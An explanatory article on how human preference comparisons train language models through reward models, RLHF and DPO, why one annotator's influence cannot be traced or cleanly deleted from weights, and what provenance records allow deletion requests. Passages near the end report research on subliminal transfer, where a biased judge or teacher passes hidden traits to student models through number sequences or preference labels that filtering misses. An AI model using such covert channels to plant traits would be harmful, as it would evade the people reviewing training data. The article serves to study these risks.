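# Auditing and deleting the preference data used to align language models

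## How training uses human comparisons

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, and many of them rely on people's judgements to do so. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or a user of the product, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The record of that choice is a comparison, and a collection of comparisons is a preference dataset. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a response. Auditing a preference dataset means finding out what it contains, which models were trained on it and how it affected them. Deleting part of it means removing some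 of the records, and perhaps their effects on the models.

Suppose a company trains a model on several hundred thousand human comparisons and releases it. An annotator who supplied 200 of them then asks the company to delete those 200. Two hundred is a realistic number. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, with a median of 67 per person. By their count, HH-RLHF, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic, holds 169,352 comparisons from only 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The company's options depend on where the annotator's 200 records went during training, which varies by training method.

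### What a comparison contains

The record below is invented. Most of its fields follow PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between 1,500 participants and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My father has dementia and no longer recognises me. Should I tell him who I am at every visit? |
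| Response A | Yes. Remind him gently when you arrive, so that he has a chance to place you. |
| Response B | You don't have to. If being corrected upsets him, greet him warmly and let him lead. |
| Label | B preferred |
| Scores, 1 to 100 | A: 41, B: 78 |
| Annotator | Pseudonymous ID, linked to a survey profile |
| Author of the prompt | The annotator |
| Source of the responses | Names and providers of the two models |
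| Time | Date and hour of completion, duration in seconds |
| Consent | Version of the form, permitted uses, last day to withdraw |
| Comment | "A sounds like a test he is going to fail." |

The training formulas below use only the prompt, the two responses and the label. Datasets differ a good deal in how much of the rest, the metadata, they keep. PRISM has one consent form for everybody, so the consent row is an addition here. Community Alignment has a written explanation for 44% of its comparisons, while the public HH-RLHF data does not show which annotator made which choice.

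The prompt is often the most personal part of a comparison. PRISM's participants wrote their own, and Kirk and colleagues describe conversations about abortion, religion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships. They replaced each participant's worker ID with a pseudonym and checked the text for names and contact details, but they accept that somebody might still identify a participant. Their consent form let people withdraw data for 14 days after submission. The maintainers also promise to remove a person's entries from the dataset within 30 days of verifying the requester's identity. The licence allows others to develop AI systems with the data, but the promise does not mention models already trained on a copy.

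An annotator who remembers making 200 choices may have 600 or more rows in a training file, because one choice can produce several comparisons. In Community Alignment, an annotator picks the best of four responses, and a developer can split that choice into three pairs, each matching the winner against one of the others. PRISM's participants scored up to four responses to an opening prompt, which gives up to six pairs.

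### Fitting a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons first go into a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score. Developers usually start it from a language model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses to imitate. They add a final layer that outputs one number. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, it reads:

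$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred (w for "win"), and $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected (l for "lose"). The score of a response is $r$. The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, and large positive numbers approach 1. If the reward model scores $y_w$ at 1.2 and $y_l$ at 0.9, the difference is 0.3 and the probability is 0.574.

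A reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because the scale has no fixed zero. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open reward model gave the preferred responses in HH-RLHF an average score of −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. The negative average does not mean the preferred responses are bad.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights, written $\phi$, to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss:

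$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and the logarithm is natural. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the reward model already ranks it correctly by a wide margin, and a lot if the model ranks it the wrong way round. Neither formula includes the annotator's identity, so when two people disagree about the same pair, their labels push the same score difference in opposite directions.

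### Training the policy against the reward model

The developer then trains the language model itself, which in this setting is called the policy, to write responses that score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The term before the minus sign is the average score of the policy's rollouts, which are the responses it generates during training. The term after it penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen earlier copy of the policy, usually the one from SFT. The size of the penalty is set by $\beta$.

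$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, write it as the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. For example, if a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.019 points of reward, so the shift improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than that.

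The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on responses fairly similar to those it learned from. A policy that moves far enough from those responses will produce text that scores highly without being good. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Several algorithms can do this training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is now common, the policy writes a batch of rollouts for the same prompt and the reward model scores them. The update then makes the rollouts that score above the batch's average more probable and the others less probable. This step does not use the annotator's two responses.

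### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has a known solution. The best possible policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that relation for the score gives:

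$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is a sum over every response the model could write, which makes it impractical to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss produces a loss on the policy. For a single comparison it is:

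$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction is the probability of a response under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Its logarithm $h_\theta$, the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if less probable. Training minimises the average of this loss over the preference dataset.

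In the dementia example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that, at one update partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response B and −1 for the rejected response A. The policy now gives B about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and A about 0.37 times. Multiplying the log-ratios by $\beta$ gives scores of 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The modelled probability that the annotator prefers B is $\sigma(0.3)$ = 0.574, and the loss is −log $\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.554. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

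The gradient, which tells the training program how to change each weight, is for this one comparison:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,(g_w - g_l)$$

The coefficient in front is 0.1 × $\sigma(-0.3)$, or about 0.043. The term $g_w$ belongs to the preferred response and $g_l$ to the rejected one. Each is a list with one entry for every weight in the model, giving the rate at which the response's log-probability rises as that weight increases. In plain gradient descent, the program subtracts A's list from B's, multiplies by 0.043 and by a small step size, and adds the result to the weights. In practice, it averages over a batch of comparisons before updating the weights.

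The coefficient depends on how the policy already ranks the pair. It was 0.05 at the start. It would be 0.057 with a margin of −0.3, where the policy ranks the pair the wrong way, and below 0.005 with a margin of 3. The same comparison can therefore have a larger or smaller effect on the weights depending on what the model has already learned from other comparisons, which is part of the reason nobody can later identify the weights that hold this annotator's choice.

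A comparison can also affect DPO through the reference model. Developers often reuse public comparisons whose responses came from another model. If they do not have that model, Rafailov and colleagues advise training a reference model on the preferred responses alone. The annotator's chosen responses then shape both the policy and the frozen reference model that the loss compares it with. Anyone trying to remove the influence of those 200 comparisons would have to deal with both models.

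### What reaches the policy

DPO trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, while RLHF trains it on its own responses, scored by a reward model fitted to the comparisons. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares the two objectives and bases its argument that DPO exposes more about its training records mainly on this difference. In theory, both methods aim at the same best policy. But the gradient in DPO is computed from the exact two responses the annotator compared, while the policy's gradient in RLHF is computed only from text the policy wrote.

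Liu and colleagues point out that there is no direct way to make an RLHF policy unlearn a comparison, because a comparison contains a prompt and two responses, while a policy produces one response to a prompt. They instead change the reward model first and then retrain the policy against the altered scores.

The methods are less distinct than their formulas suggest. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separates offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, from online methods, which learn from responses generated during training. The online group includes versions of DPO that may train the policy on pairs no person has compared.

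A developer can also use the prompts from a comparison dataset without the labels, since the RLHF objective draws its prompts from a dataset. Chang and colleagues, a team at Amazon, dropped the HH-RLHF examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses and trained their model on the remaining 75,815 prompts. The preferences came from a reward model that another developer had published. If the annotator of the 200 comparisons had contributed to HH-RLHF, the policy's training would have used the prompts without directly using the choices between responses.

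The human choices that did affect the model were made earlier and reached it through the reward model. That reward model belongs to the family that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced, which draws on a mixture of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People supervised part of the curation, and language models judged the rest. The Amazon team commissioned no new human annotation, but its model depends on a large number of human choices that the team did not collect and has no obvious way to look up.

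### AI feedback, automatic checks and current practice

In AI feedback, a language model called the AI annotator supplies the label. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method and the best-known form of AI feedback, a model judges its own responses against a written list of principles and rewrites them to fit. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this moves decisions from the people who contribute data to the judging model and whoever writes its instructions. On 300 sampled prompts, *TaP* (2025) found that human and AI annotators agreed in roughly 80% of cases, and in up to 90% for some pairings. AI annotators agreed with one another more often than human annotators did, though that may reflect shared tendencies as much as accuracy. With AI feedback there may be no human label to delete, but a user may still have written the prompt, and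 the AI annotator may have learned from human comparisons.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as RLHF with a fixed, rule-based verifier in place of the learned reward model. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and the result is the reward. RLVR needs no comparisons in principle, but they can still influence training through the value function, a helper network that estimates how much reward a half-written response will earn. In the recipe that *OLMo-Detect* follows for its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, this network starts as a copy of a reward model that was trained on comparisons.

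Developers now combine these methods in sequence. According to *WildTrace* (2026), modern recipes typically include SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and *OLMo-Detect* runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Chang and colleagues use eight stages and put RLHF last, because a learned reward is the easiest kind for a policy to exploit and they want to optimize against it for as short a time as possible. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists SFT, four reinforcement-learning stages and a final step that merges the resulting specialist models into one, with no separate stage for human comparisons.

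The order of the training stages matters for deletion because each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. If the 200 comparisons were used in a DPO stage in the middle, the policy they helped shape then generated the rollouts for every later stage.

### Three meanings of "delete"

The annotator's request could mean three different things, and a company may do one of them while the annotator expects another.

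The company can erase the stored record by finding and removing the rows in its dataset and in any copies. PRISM's maintainers promise this kind of removal. It keeps the comparisons out of future training but does not change any existing model.

It can try to remove the records' influence on the weights, so that the model becomes what it would have been without the 200 comparisons. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress how little this resembles deleting records from a database. No part of a model holds a particular record, and the straightforward way to remove one is to train a new model without it.

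The company can instead suppress outputs, for instance with a filter that stops the model from repeating the sentence about the father with dementia, which may not change the weights at all. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that stronger suppression doesn't necessarily mean better removal. Suppression also works poorly for comparisons. A filter can match a sentence from a prompt, but the main effect of a preference is a tendency, such as gentler advice or shorter answers, which has no fixed string to match.

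Removing the influence of particular examples may not remove the behaviour they taught. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to recognise shapes and a request to delete two circles and a star from its training data. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles but gets the star wrong, because the data still contains many other circles but few other stars. Both results are correct, because the aim was only to undo what those examples added. The paper calls this "untraining" and proposes reserving "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, although most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both.

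Most comparisons closely resemble others in the data. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, and if someone who sided with the majority on those prompts has their comparisons deleted, near-duplicates from other annotators remain. Suppose an annotator's 200 deleted comparisons favoured gentle advice, and thousands of others did too. A model perfectly retrained without the 200 will still give gentle advice, and the annotator may reasonably suspect that nothing was deleted.

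The law and the company's own policies determine which of the three it owes the annotator. In any case, the order in which it acts matters. Retraining from scratch requires only the remaining data, but the methods that use less compute by editing an existing model require the records being removed as input. If a company erases the 200 rows on the day the request arrives, it may no longer have the data it needs to remove their influence from the model with these methods.

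## Why one comparison cannot be located in the weights

Suppose the company still has the annotator's 200 rows and starts with the comparison about the father with dementia. To remove its effect by hand, the company would need to know which weights the comparison changed and by how much. Nobody can tell this from the finished weights, because training mixes the comparison with others at every stage.

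### From the file to the reward model

RLHF first uses the comparison to train the reward model. The training program averages the comparison's gradient with those of the others in a batch of, say, 64. Since every gradient has an entry for every weight, no group of weights belongs to the dementia comparison alone. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) points out that removing one example from an averaged batch also changes the number the program divides by. If the dementia comparison were deleted, each of the other 63 gradients would make up 1/63 of the update instead of 1/64.

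Later updates then alter the comparison's effect, including updates whose batches do not contain it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive a formula for this under plain gradient descent. In slightly simplified notation it is:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_t + \frac{\eta}{B}\,\delta_t\, g_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is how far the model's weights at update $t$ would shift per unit of weight taken away from the comparison, $g_t$ is the comparison's gradient, $\eta$ is the step size, and $B$ is the batch size. The indicator $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains the comparison and 0 otherwise. The matrix $H_t$ is the batch's average curvature, or how quickly the gradients change as the model's weights change, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

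The last term divides by the batch size, so averaging shrinks the comparison's effect there. The first term multiplies the existing effect at every update until training ends. In an invented model with one weight, a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each update multiplies the effect by 0.8, leaving about 11% of it after ten updates. With a curvature of −2, each update multiplies the effect by 1.2, making it about six times as large after ten. Negative curvature can occur because a neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped everywhere. In a real model the multiplier is a matrix, so it also spreads an effect on one weight to others.

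The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also retains information about past gradients. Adam, the common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, called moments. One averages recent gradients and the other averages their squares. With the usual settings, a new gradient contributes 10% of the first average, then 9% one update later and about 1% after 20 updates. The average of squares, which scales the step for each weight, takes nearly 700 updates to lose half of a gradient's contribution. Two models with identical weights but different moments can therefore diverge as soon as training continues, so *Unlearning at Scale* counts the moments as part of what a deletion has to restore.

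Some of this memory can remain after the optimizer discards the numbers it stored. *Form and Function* (2026) tested deletion with a second-order optimizer, which estimates curvature from a fixed number of recent steps. Errors from the deleted data persisted after the optimizer had dropped the affected steps, even on a simple bowl-shaped objective. *Shape of Memory* (2026) also found traces of deleted information in the state of second-order optimizers. Both results concern second-order methods, so they don't settle how long a comparison's influence lasts when a developer trains with Adam.

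### From the reward model to the rollouts

The finished reward model scores responses slightly differently from one trained without the comparison, including responses that aren't about dementia. Reinforcement learning then applies the altered scores to every rollout. Some of the difference cancels because GRPO compares each rollout's score with the average for its batch, so a change that raises all the scores for a prompt equally has no effect. The remaining differences change which rollouts become more probable.

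The altered policy then generates different rollouts, and the next update trains on those. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, call this a circular dependency between data and model, and warn that a method which ignores it may make errors that compound exponentially over rounds. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) therefore counts the changed future data as part of a record's influence, and Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, measure the effect of that change separately from the effect that passes through the weights. A policy trained without the dementia comparison would have learned from some texts that are not in the company's logs.

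DPO skips these steps, but its batches and optimizer mix comparisons in the same way.

The company cannot isolate the comparison by training two models, one with it and one without, and subtracting one set of weights from the other. Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that training twice on identical data generally gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random. The subtraction would therefore include these random differences as well as the comparison's effect. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods of estimating a record's influence gave inconsistent scores for this reason when the training data was merely reshuffled.

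### A model with one feature

The averaging and the multiplying are easier to see in a much smaller reward model, with a single weight $w$ that it adds to the score of the longer of two responses. It learns from 100 comparisons, in 70 of which the annotator preferred the longer response. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest where $\sigma(w)$ = 0.7, which gives $w$ = ln(70/30) = 0.847. Without one of those 70 comparisons, the weight is ln(69/30) = 0.833.

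Whichever of the 70 the company removes, the effect on the weight is the same, because the weight depends only on the ratio of the two counts. A comparison has no location in the simplest sense that even someone who knew the weight exactly couldn't tell whether a particular annotator had contributed.

If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses that differ only in length, the ideal policy chooses the longer one with odds of $\exp(w/\beta) = (70/30)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the odds are 5.44 to 1, a probability of 84.5%. After the deletion, they are 5.29 to 1, or 84.1%. This small drop applies to every prompt, and about four in 1,000 such choices would change from the longer response to the shorter one.

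Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that when a share $p$ of annotators prefers a response, the ideal policy gives it a probability proportional to its reference probability times $p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the annotators' preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. At those powers, a 70–30 split makes the policy nearly certain to give the majority response, and deleting one comparison doesn't change that.

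With other splits the same exponent magnifies the deletion. The table shows what happens when the company removes one comparison from the majority side.

| Split | Fitted weight | Ideal policy, β = 0.5 | Ideal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 0.847 → 0.833 | 84.5% → 84.1% | 99.98% → 99.98% |
| 51 to 50 | 0.020 → 0 | 51.0% → 50% | 54.9% → 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.693 → 0 | 80% → 50% | 99.9% → 50% |

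At $\beta$ = 0.01, the near-tie in the second row would fall from 88% to 50%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that a small gap between two reward model scores can shift a lot of probability, so errors that look minor in the reward model may be large in the policy.

Real training does not reach the ideal policy, so the percentages are limits, not forecasts. Experiments do show a shift in the same direction. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions where two demographic groups gave different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the data from 0 to 100%. On questions the training data covered, the models ended up more one-sided than their data, whether training used SFT alone or added DPO, GRPO or both. Training sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated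 the imbalance least. They suggest this is because once most rollouts give the same answer, their rewards barely differ and GRPO has little left to learn from.

### Common and rare preferences

The last row of the table shows a rare topic with only three comparisons in the whole dataset. Removing one of the two that agree takes the weight from 0.69 to 0, which erases the preference. In general, removing one of $k$ comparisons on the majority side lowers the weight by ln($k$/($k$−1)), or roughly 1/$k$ when $k$ is large. If the company removes the dissenting comparison instead, the model can become more extreme. The remaining two comparisons agree, so the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, and only early stopping or an added penalty keeps the weight finite.

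For the annotator with 200 comparisons, the effect of deletion depends less on the number of rows than on how many other people labelled similar comparisons. Suppose all 200 favoured the longer response, in a dataset where 70,000 comparisons favour the longer response and 30,000 favour the shorter. Deleting the 200 moves the weight from 0.847 to 0.844. If instead a few of them were nearly the only comparisons about visiting a parent with dementia, how the model responds on that subject may depend on one person's labels. The dependence is probably weaker than the three-comparison example suggests, since a real reward model scores such responses partly on features, like gentleness or length, that it learned from other topics.

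Even in a large dataset, a few preferences can change the result. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest deletions that would change the leader on several public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. Both votes recorded unusual losses by the second-placed model, to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing them moved it into first place. That model had taken part in more contests than any other, so a shortage of votes about it does not explain the result. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

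These are Bradley–Terry fits with one score per model, far simpler than a reward model, and Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes instead of picking votes at random. The result still limits what anyone can promise about deletion. Deleting any one comparison won't reverse a common preference with a clear margin, but deleting one or two can reverse a near-tie, however many other records there are.

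### Where the influence persists

If the company now erases the source file, the comparison's influence can remain in at least six other places.

| Place | How the influence got there | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Training fitted its weights to the comparison | The developer, and anyone who downloaded it |
| Stored rollouts | The policy wrote them after training on the reward model's scores | The developer |
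| Later checkpoints | Each continues from earlier weights and optimizer state | The developer |
| Labels on new data | The reward model ranked responses that no person had compared | Anyone who has the new dataset |
| Student models | Somebody trained another model on the policy's outputs | Whoever trained them |
| Released weights | The developer published a checkpoint | Anyone who downloaded them |

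Further training may not remove the effects of earlier training from later checkpoints. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained some models to have one political leaning in the first stage and reversed it in a second. When they then scaled down the weight changes from the final stage, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped back in the models that had gone from Republican to Democratic. Answers hardly changed in models that had leaned the same way throughout.

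Labels on new data can carry more than a judgement of quality. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge model instructed to love cats then picked the sequences that this instruction made most and least probable as the preferred and rejected responses. DPO on those pairs raised the student's measured preference for cats by 5.5 points over a control, and training with the labels swapped lowered it by 7.9. A second round strengthened the effect in some cases.

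The result was weaker for pandas, and the judge and student were copies of the same model. The judge also chose which two of the five sequences to pair, so it passed on more information than the single bit in each label. But nothing in the number sequences refers to an animal, and a person reading the new dataset would have no reason to remove anything.

Student models are the best-documented route. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's outputs, which is called distillation. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud and colleagues, 2026) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from number sequences alone, an effect the paper named subliminal learning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this effect with opinions that teachers had acquired in post-training, sometimes through DPO. They used pairs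 of teachers with opposite leanings, and each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of mathematics, general knowledge or common-sense reasoning. They then trained students from three model families on the answers. In every combination, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers', including on survey questions that the teachers' training had not covered.

How much of a preference passes from a teacher model to a student depends heavily on how similar the two models are. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small teacher models a preference for an animal and trained students on numbers the teachers produced. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of the students ended with a stronger preference for the animal than any control student had. When their architectures differed, 14% did, and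 the median gain among those students was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 35.3 for matching models.

Filtering the text is a poor defence. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on a teacher's paraphrases, which they filtered strictly for faithfulness to the original. The students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal still rose by up to 19 percentage points.

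All of these experiments used teachers or judges with a strong, deliberate bias, so none of them shows that the effect of a single comparison survives distillation. A student would probably have acquired a common preference anyway. A rare preference created by one annotator's labels is the harder case, because the student's developer may have no record of that annotator.

### Whether the change is permanent

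The effect of training data is not permanent while the company still has the model, because the company can train again without the comparison, or roll back to a checkpoint from before the comparison was first used and continue without it. It would have to do the same for the reward model, and then produce new rollouts and labels. The company cannot get the same result by subtracting what the comparison added.

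*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) proposed that developers log the weight change from every batch and, when a deletion request arrives, subtract the changes from batches that contained the person's data. The paper notes that undoing the second of three batches does not give the model that the first and third alone would have produced, because the third update would have been different without the second.

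The length weight $w$ shows the size of the error. If it starts at 0, three updates with a step size of 1, each from one comparison that favours the longer response, each add $\sigma(-w)$. The weight goes to 0.5, then 0.878, then 1.171. Subtracting the 0.378 added by the second update leaves 0.793, but training on only the first and third comparisons gives 0.878. The subtraction removes too much because the third update would have been larger without the second.

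A real batch contains several comparisons, so subtracting its logged update also removes what the others contributed. Storage is another obstacle. For a model with 8 billion weights, one logged update at two bytes per weight takes 16 gigabytes. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports no known use of the method on a large language model and relies on ordinary saved checkpoints instead.

Adding comparisons that favour the opposite answer does not cleanly reverse the effect of the original ones either. When Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one-sided models further with DPO on a balanced set of opinions, the models changed little. The most one-sided models returned to neutral only with data in which a clear majority of opinions favoured the other side, and the amount needed depended on how far the model already leaned.

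"Permanent" is a fair description of weights the company has released. The company can publish a retrained model and ask people to switch, but it cannot retrain or erase the copies on other people's machines, or the student models others have already distilled from them.

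## Keeping records of where each comparison came from and where it was used

Nobody can determine a comparison's influence from the finished weights, so the company can answer the annotator only from records it made at the time. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes provenance (where data came from) from lineage (how it changed afterwards). The company needs both to handle a deletion request, because it has to find the person's comparisons and then the models trained on them.

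### What the record contains

The lineage record below is an invented example for the comparison about the father with dementia. The last column shows what the company could not find out if each field were missing.

| Field | Example | What the company could not find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison ID | c-88213, pair 2 of 3 from choice k-29405 | Whether it has found every row that one choice produced |
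| Annotator | Pseudonym a-5f1c, supplied by vendor B | Which rows belong to the person asking |
| Author of the prompt | The annotator | Whose words stay in the file if it deletes only the label |
| Consent terms | Form 4: training and internal research | Whether the next training run may use the comparison |
| Instructions shown | Guideline 12 | Whether the label reflects the annotator's view or the company's rule |
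| Response models | Names and versions of both | Whether another developer's model shaped the data |
| AI annotator | None (otherwise model version and prompt version) | Which labels to redo if a judging prompt proves biased |
| Filters | Passed deduplication and the length filter | Whether the comparison reached training at all |
| Dataset hash | File prefs-7, hash beginning 9b3e | Whether the archived file is the one the run read |
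| Runs and checkpoints | DPO run 41, all checkpoints | Which models to retrain, and from what point |
| Reward models | RM-6, which scored rollouts in runs 44 and 45 | Which policies learned from the comparison without reading it |
| Recipients | One university laboratory | Whom to tell about the deletion |

The instructions given to annotators are easy to overlook. Suppose guideline 12 told them to prefer the shorter response whenever both were accurate. Many of the 200 labels would then reflect the company's rule, but an auditor who hadn't seen the guideline might conclude that most people prefer shorter responses.

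When an AI model labels the comparisons, the record needs the model version and the prompt version as well as the model's name. Providers update models without renaming them, and a developer may rewrite the judging prompt between batches. If someone later discovers that one version of the prompt favoured long answers, the developer can use the recorded version number to find the affected labels.

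The company can store a hash of the dataset file with each training run, and a list of comparison IDs with each file, instead of writing every run into every comparison's record. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file changes the hash. With 300,000 comparisons and 40 runs that each read the whole file, this takes 40 links from runs to files instead of 12 million from runs to comparisons. These records don't preserve the order in which a run read the comparisons, which belongs in the replay log that permits exact reconstruction.

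### The request with good and poor records

The annotator gives the company a worker ID from vendor B. With good records, the company can look up the matching pseudonym and find the annotator's 200 choices, stored as 600 pairs. According to the filter log, 42 of those pairs never reached training. The company still has to erase them from its raw files, but they did not influence the weights through training. The other 558 pairs are in prefs-7, which the company used for DPO run 41 and for reward model RM-6. RM-6 scored the rollouts in runs 44 and 45, and the company released the last checkpoint of run 45. The company also sent prefs-7 to a university.

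The company now has a complete list of everything the request affects: one dataset file with an outside copy, one reward model and three policy runs, one of which is public. It can use the list to decide which of these it needs to change, which may not be all of them.

Suppose the company kept only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The annotator remembers the question about dementia, and a text search finds its three rows. But most of the annotator's other choices were between responses to prompts that the company had written and shown to many people, so no one can tell from the text which of those choices were this annotator's.

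The company could delete everything vendor B supplied. If that is 40,000 comparisons, it would lose 200 for every one the annotator asked about, perhaps including the only ones on some rare topics. It would also have to treat every model trained since the file arrived as affected. Testing the models is a poor substitute for the missing records, since the best methods in *OLMo-Detect* reached an average AUC of only 0.68, where random guessing scores 0.5.

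### How pooled comparisons lose their annotators

Developers often pool comparisons from several vendors and public datasets, which can make it hard to trace a comparison to the person who made it. Each vendor assigns its own worker IDs and may not share workers' names. Somebody who works for two vendors has two IDs, and the developer cannot tell that both belong to the same person. If a vendor closes or erases its list of workers, the developer can no longer find out whom an ID refers to.

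Merging files can erase the record of who made each comparison. The simplest way to combine sources is to keep only the columns they share, usually the prompt and the two responses. Merging PRISM with the public HH-RLHF data this way would drop PRISM's pseudonyms, because HH-RLHF has no annotator IDs. Even if the merged file keeps IDs, deduplication can remove some of them. If two annotators made the same choice about the same pair, the program keeps one row and one ID. When the other annotator asks for deletion, the company finds nothing, although that person's judgement is still in the file under someone else's pseudonym.

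Public datasets also reuse one another's data. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, had language models read the documentation of 83 widely used post-training datasets and trace their sources. They found a network of 430 datasets connected by 971 links. One of the 83, open-instruct-v1, was 46% redundant because its sources overlapped. Another, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the problems in Omni-MATH, a mathematics test. Its creators had not included the test directly, but two of their sources had already absorbed it.

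Li and colleagues looked for duplicated and leaked test questions in post-training data generally, including comparisons. Duplication can also undo a deletion, because if a developer removes a person's rows from one source, a second source may reintroduce them. The method depends on documentation, so it cannot identify a source that a dataset's creators never mentioned.

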